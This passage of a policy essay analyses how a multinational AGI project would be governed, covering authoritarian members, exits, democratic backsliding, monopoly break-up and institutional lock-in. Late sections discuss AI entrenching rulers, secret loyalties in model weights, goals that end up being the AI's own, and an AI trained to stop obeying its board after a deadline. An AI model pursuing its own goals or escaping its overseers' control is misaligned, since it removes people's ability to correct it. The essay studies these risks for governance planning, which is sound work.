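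A veto would not reduce the 10 per cent chance, in that model, that the host state seizes the site. China could keep a balance of power after a seizure only if it had its own current copy of the weights and the computers to run them. Both are things the other members would be least willing to give it. Without them, China would be in much the position the Soviet Union feared in 1946, bound by an institution that its rivals controlled.

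China's resistance would not help everyone, either. Beijing would object to an American president who used the AI to dominate China, but perhaps not to one who used it against American journalists. The two countries' leaders might even agree to let each other do as they liked at home. At their November summit, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That was diplomatic flattery, but an AGI could give two leaders the means to keep themselves in power.

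Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, who are among the advocates of inclusion, would open their consortium to every country. Prominent Chinese figures have called for other forms of cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has argued that hostility between the two countries makes AI's risks harder to manage. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the long-term prospects for Chinese-American cooperation on AI as "promising". These are calls for dialogue, common rules and wider access, not for China to stop its own frontier work and join a single AGI project.

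### How authoritarian states behave in shared institutions

Interpol, which helps police forces in 196 countries cooperate, has both democratic and authoritarian members. A member can ask it to issue a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find someone and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it from political activity, but governments have used red notices against their critics.

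In November 2018, police in Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and had refugee status in Australia. Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him. Interpol cancelled it within days because its policy protects refugees, but Thailand held him for more than two months. An AGI project that let members use its models could be misused in the same way. A government might call a dissident a terrorist and ask the AI to find him, and the project might learn the truth only afterwards.

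Interpol also shows how little a senior post may protect its holder. Meng Hongwei became Interpol's president in 2016 while serving as China's vice-minister of public security. In September 2018 he disappeared on a trip to China, and Interpol then received his resignation. A Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. Whether or not he was guilty, his government had removed the head of an international organisation without asking the other members.

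Interpol kept authoritarian states as members but limited what some of them could do. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped Russia from sending wanted-person alerts directly to other countries and made it submit them to headquarters for checking. An AGI project could similarly review a distrusted member's requests before a model answered them.

A veto can also end monitoring, as happened at the UN. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored whether countries were obeying the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was suspected of buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the panel's renewal, and the panel closed. Inspectors of an AGI project would be safer if their mandate continued until members voted to end it, because a veto could then block an attempt to remove them.

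Organisations in which most members are authoritarian may also help those members' rulers stay in power. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (2023), Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard found that countries belonging to such regional organisations were less likely to become democracies. Secure dictatorships may be more likely to join them, which would explain some of the link. The finding is much more relevant to a worldwide project that gave each country one vote than to a project in which one or two authoritarian states joined a democratic majority.

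#### CERN and Russia

CERN, the physics laboratory that many proposals for a joint AGI project are named after, has had to end a partnership with an authoritarian state. Russia was an observer, never a full member, and its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement that had to be renewed every five years. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let the agreement lapse on 30 November 2024, which ended the participation of several hundred researchers at Russian institutes. Russian scientists employed elsewhere could stay.

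CERN only partly broke with Russia, because it continued to work with an international institute near Moscow that gets most of its money from Russia. But CERN could act without Russia's consent because Russia had no vote and the agreement had an end date. It also had few secrets to protect, since it publishes its research. A country that left an AGI project would take its engineers' knowledge with it, and perhaps a copy of the weights.

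### When a democratic founder changes

Admitting only democracies does not guarantee that they will stay democratic. Goldsmith's count of illegal power grabs by national leaders implies a rate of about 1 per cent per country per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine founders would suffer such a power grab within ten years is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

Established democracies may face a far lower rate, but even at a fifth of Goldsmith's, the chance would be 16 per cent.

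South Korea, one of MacAskill's proposed founders, came close to authoritarian rule in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote the order down in less than three hours, and the constitutional court removed Yoon the following April. If Yoon had sent obedient AI instead of soldiers, the legislators might not have reached the chamber.

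MacAskill's draft treaty has no democratic test for membership and no specific procedure for suspending a founder. Adding a test would be difficult. If it required members to be liberal democracies, the United States would already fail it by V-Dem's classification. If free elections were enough, a government could spend years weakening its courts and press before it lost its vote.

The European Union has a procedure of this kind, and it is hard to use. The EU can suspend the votes of a member that seriously breaches its democratic standards, but every other member must first agree that the breach exists. When the European Parliament began the process against Hungary in 2018, Poland's government, which faced a similar complaint, promised to block it. Withholding money was easier because it required only a qualified majority. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for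 Hungary.

In a joint AGI project, the United States would be the most dangerous member if it became authoritarian, because it would have most of the votes and half the computing power. Expelling it would leave the other founders with a treaty but without much of the AI, which the United States would keep. A rule against authoritarian members therefore works best against the least powerful countries.

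### Benefits without votes

Under Forethought's terms for outsiders in good standing, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project's profits. That is a small reward for giving up frontier AI, so the offer's appeal depends mainly on model access, trade and the promise to respect China's sovereignty. The draft also includes a "fair share" of newly valuable resources but does not define "fair".

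China would have good reason to doubt such promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A country that gave up frontier AI in return for a promise would take a similar risk. If the other side had superintelligence, that country would have even less chance than Ukraine of rebuilding what it gave up.

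Inspection rights could make the promise easier to believe. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's factory without learning how to build its missiles. Chinese inspectors at an AGI project might check how much computing power it used and for what general purpose, without copying the weights. Their job would be harder than the missile inspectors' because a cyberattack can be launched over a network without anything physical leaving the site.

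Another possibility is to give China a narrow veto. China could block military use of the AI against other countries, or a change to the rule that the AI must not be loyal to one state, but it could not block a new medical model or direct the project's research. The veto would cover the decisions China has most reason to fear and reduce the risk of deadlock on other decisions. The United States would still have to accept a Chinese veto over some of its most valuable military technology.

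### US-China contacts in 2026

The two governments are a long way from any of these arrangements. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance, according to *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026). At a second summit in Washington in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

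On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest item in the table to inspection rights, but each government would still test its own country's models. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

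Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

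Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. At the same briefing, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That policy could obstruct even a joint project among allies, since MacAskill's plan would put half the computing power outside the United States.

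None of these agreements gives either country a vote on the other's AI, a share of its profits or a copy of its weights. A joint project would also require both countries to stop building frontier AI separately, while the dialogue is based on the assumption that they will continue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

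## Which arrangement could be undone?

The United States and China could end their AI dialogue with a single announcement, because neither has given up anything it would need to recover. Members of a joint AGI project would have stopped their own frontier work, so they could not easily return to where they started. They might want to undo the arrangement by changing its rules, leaving it, or recovering power that someone has abused. The table shows what each would take.

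| Arrangement | Changing the rules | Leaving | Recovering power after abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Enough votes to amend the treaty | A member can go, but the AI stays behind | The other members must act against whoever holds the machines |
| National winner | A new law or a new government | Citizens can emigrate, but other countries have nothing to leave | Elections, courts or resistance inside the country |
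| Competing projects | Regulation in each country | Customers can change supplier | Rivals and governments need comparable AI |

### How international organisations end

International organisations end fairly often. Of 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them had ended within a decade. Organisations with few members were more likely to end, though this could be because failing organisations lose members. Large and important organisations have been more durable. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have ended since 1815.

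Dissolving an organisation does not necessarily give its members their power back. Nearly half of the 218 dissolved organisations merged with another or had a successor that took over some of their work. The League of Nations had shrunk from 58 members to 23 when it dissolved in 1946, and taking over its offices in Geneva would not have let anyone dominate the world. But if a joint AGI project dissolved, its data centres and model weights would remain, and the state that held them would have a national project.

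An organisation can also survive without doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52 per cent as functioning, 38 per cent as "zombies" and 10 per cent as dead. A zombie still showed some activity, such as holding meetings, but its members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicted from their wealth, distance and other basic facts. Trade is an imperfect test because an organisation might fail to increase it but succeed at something else. West Africa's main economic bloc, for example, did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

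Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and make policy independently. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests checking whether an organisation is stagnating by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record. This might not work for an AGI project, because its board could meet every month and its engineers could be busier than ever even if the board no longer controlled anything. Outsiders would have to check whether the AI still followed the board's instructions.

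### Leaving without the AI

Countries rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, in data covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. That is less than one withdrawal per organisation. About half of the countries that left later returned. The United States, for instance, left UNESCO under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

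Most threats to leave international organizations are attempts to bargain, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 per cent of them. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for his country and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that leaving rarely brings deep reform by itself.

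A member state's withdrawal rarely destroys an international organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 532 organisations and found that withdrawals did not, on average, make an organisation more likely to die. Withdrawals by founding members did increase the risk. Withdrawals by economically powerful members were associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members then carried out reforms or became more united, or because the powerful member came back.

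An AGI project might also survive a withdrawal, but the effect on power would depend on which country left. If New Zealand withdrew from MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", it would take home its staff and stop paying. Under the draft treaty, the organisation owns the models, so New Zealand would have no legal claim to a copy. It would also lose its member's right to buy frontier chips. If it then trained a frontier model without permission, it would lose its good standing and all AI-related trade. If the United States withdrew, it would already have half the computing power on its own soil.

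Organisations that decide by majority or weighted voting are more likely to have an exit clause than those that require unanimity, probably because weaker states want protection against being outvoted. MacAskill's draft uses weighted voting but has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A small founding state might therefore have to argue about whether it could leave.

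A stronger exit right would let a departing member take a copy of the weights and its share of the chips. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, each would take just under 2 per cent of the chips. At Forethought's illustrative 100,000-fold pace, the loss of computing power alone would put a departing member about four months behind, and having fewer chips would also slow its research. If all eight left together and kept the half of the data centres outside the United States, they would be nearly level with the United States. But the project would have lost its monopoly, and its members might start racing one another.

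*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that markets and other governments may be less willing to trust a country that has backed out of a commitment. This could also deter a small country that still needed loans and allies from leaving. The loss of trust would matter much less to a country with an AGI that could replace what its allies supplied.

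### Recovering a national project

If one country won the race, the rules it set would be fairly easy to change while it remained a democracy, because a new government could replace the project's leaders. But if a president had used the AI to weaken elections and courts, the country would first have to restore them.

Countries have reversed democratic decline before. Researchers at V-Dem, the institute that measures democracy, call it a "U-turn" when a period of decline is closely followed by one of improvement. They identify both periods from changes in an index that combines experts' ratings of matters such as fair elections and free speech.

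Critics can object that a U-turn may not last, since a country can improve enough to count as a success and then decline again after the next election. The ratings also depend on experts' judgement. If experts are too gloomy about one government and too hopeful about its replacement, both the decline and the recovery will look larger than they were. The count also mixes democracies that stopped a leader early with countries that had already become dictatorships, where recovery is much harder.

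Recovery can be partial, as it was in Poland. The Law and Justice party governed for eight years and brought the courts under greater political control, then lost its majority in the October 2023 election. The new government promised to restore judicial independence, but a president allied with Law and Justice could block its laws, and undoing the party's appointments took years.

Past democratic recoveries are a poor guide to a country with AGI because earlier leaders needed people to count votes, police protests and run ministries. A leader could use AI to make recovery much less likely without abolishing elections. Suppose a would-be autocrat has a 30 per cent chance of losing each election and leaving office. The chance of staying in office through five elections is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. If surveillance and personalised propaganda cut the chance of losing each election to 5 per cent,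 the chance of staying in office through all five rises to 77 per cent.

People in other countries would have even fewer ways to recover power because, unlike the members of a joint project, they would have no board seats or data centres of their own to use against the winner.

### Merging and splitting projects

Governments can merge several competing projects more easily than they can divide a joint one. To merge them, governments would have to agree on a treaty and force or persuade the companies to pool their chips and staff. That would be difficult, but everything the new project needed would already exist.

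A monopoly would be harder to reverse because its former rivals would have lost their ability to compete. Their best engineers would have joined the project or moved to other work. The companies might also have sold their chips, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. If effective computing power at the frontier grew tenfold a year, a company that stopped for two years would be a hundred times behind when it restarted.

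The break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, suggests that a legal remedy could be slow. The US government sued the company in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone services ten years later. Its local operating companies already had networks and employees, so the new regional companies did not have to start from nothing.

In one respect, an AI monopoly would be easier to break up than a telephone monopoly, because the project could give five new companies copies of its weights, which a telephone company cannot do with its cables. But those companies would all start with the same model, including any secret loyalty built into it. They would also need their own chips and staff who understood the model, and the project would have to cooperate with the break-up.

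This difference gives governments a reason to delay a merger while they are unsure. Suppose a merger has a 30 per cent chance of being a mistake, another year of research would settle the question, and a mistaken merger would be as bad as one competitor pulling irreversibly ahead. Waiting is better if the chance of a competitor doing so during that year is 10 per cent, but merging immediately is better if it is 40 per cent. Current leads between companies are small, but they could grow quickly once AI does most of the companies' research.

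Competition can also lead to things that nobody can undo, such as the release of a model's weights. Downloaded copies will give their owners less of an advantage as newer models appear, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could still do so years after it had become obsolete for business. Governments could restrict the chips needed to run the largest models, although better software might let people run similar ones on fewer chips. If a joint project released weights after a two-thirds vote, that release would be just as irreversible.

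### Could an institution preserve itself indefinitely?

Governments and organisations have usually changed eventually because people die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change and let an institution pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. Their argument is about what would be possible and does not show that anyone will do it.

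An institution would first need to preserve its goals accurately. It could store them digitally, along with AI systems able to interpret them, and keep copies in several places. Suppose there are nine copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption every year, and the institution repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. The chance that at least five are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 80 million, although a single cyberattack might corrupt all nine.

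The institution would also have to apply its goals to situations its founders had not foreseen. Courts argue over what an eighteenth-century constitution means partly because nobody can ask the people who wrote it. An AI that had learned the founders' intentions in detail could answer such questions consistently. If the AI systems began to drift from those intentions, the institution could replace them with stored copies of the originals. AI could also do the work of officials and soldiers, so the institution would survive even if people lost faith in it.

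Finally, the institution would need to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could if most of the world's economic and military power supported it at the start. A joint project with a monopoly or a national winner with a decisive strategic advantage might meet this condition. A company with several strong competitors probably would not, unless they all agreed to protect the same institution.

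One objection is that the argument depends on engineers making AI reliably follow a chosen set of goals, which they can't yet guarantee. If they failed, the goals that lasted might be the AI's own. Another objection is that an institution might face a rival or a disaster its founders had never imagined. Its goals might also allow for change. If the founders wrote in its founding document that the AI should do what citizens would want after careful thought, its policies could be very different a century later.

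None of these objections applies when an institution's AI works as intended, has no strong rivals, and serves a ruler who does not want to change. A joint project would probably start with a wider range of goals than one dictator would choose, because several governments would have to agree on them. But a bad compromise could last just as long as a dictator's goals, and countries outside the project would be no more able to revise it.

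### Interim arrangements

Forethought wants the first AGI project to have temporary rules and a binding agreement to renegotiate them. MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people would do it much better after more thought and with help from AGI. They would therefore postpone permanent decisions rather than rely on nine governments to get them right during an emergency.

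The allocation of votes is one decision that would need revisiting. Forethought would fix each country's share so that no country could gain votes after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. But if real populations changed a great deal, fixed shares would become less and less fair.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the deadline for definitive terms is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2030, the interim rules would last until 2035. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee, and the appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could apparently choose the members. If the committee was slow to recognise AGI, it could delay the deadline, though not beyond 2045.

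The draft also lacks a rule for what happens if the talks fail. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any amendment, so the interim terms, which already favour it, would presumably continue.

The smaller founders would then need some other way to make the United States renegotiate. They could refuse to supply new chips or chipmaking machines, which might work while the project was still expanding. If there were a 5 per cent chance each month that the project stopped needing their supplies, the chance that it still needed them would be 54 per cent after a year and only about 5 per cent after five years. AGI would make the members better at designing permanent rules, but it would also remove the leverage the smaller members need to get those rules adopted.

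Evidence on withdrawals supports the same conclusion. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries losing power are more likely to leave an organisation, because their bargaining position will soon worsen, while rising countries have reason to wait. The smaller founders would therefore want to negotiate early, and the United States would want to delay. At Intelsat, both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to wait.

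American voters might do more than the allies could. At least one presidential election would fall within the five years, and a new president might want a fairer agreement, but might just as easily prefer to keep the 52 per cent. The project could also give up power, perhaps by handing its weights to other governments, but Forethought points out that this would be the project's own choice.

The founders could improve the smaller members' position by changing what happens when talks fail. For example, the treaty could cut the American share of the votes from 52 to 40 per cent at the deadline unless members had agreed otherwise. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate, as long as it still obeyed the treaty. An earlier deadline would also help. Members could hold the first talks when AI began to do most of the project's research, and a second round after AGI.

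The project's AI might enforce the deadline itself. Engineers could train it to stop taking the board's orders once the interim agreement expired. This would depend on the same reliability that could otherwise keep a dictator's goals in place. The other members would have to verify this training before AGI arrived and stop the host from retraining the model afterwards. They might also be reluctant to let the AI stop taking orders if a rival outside the project was catching up. Of the 218 international organisations that had ended by 2015, only four ended because their founding treaties expired.
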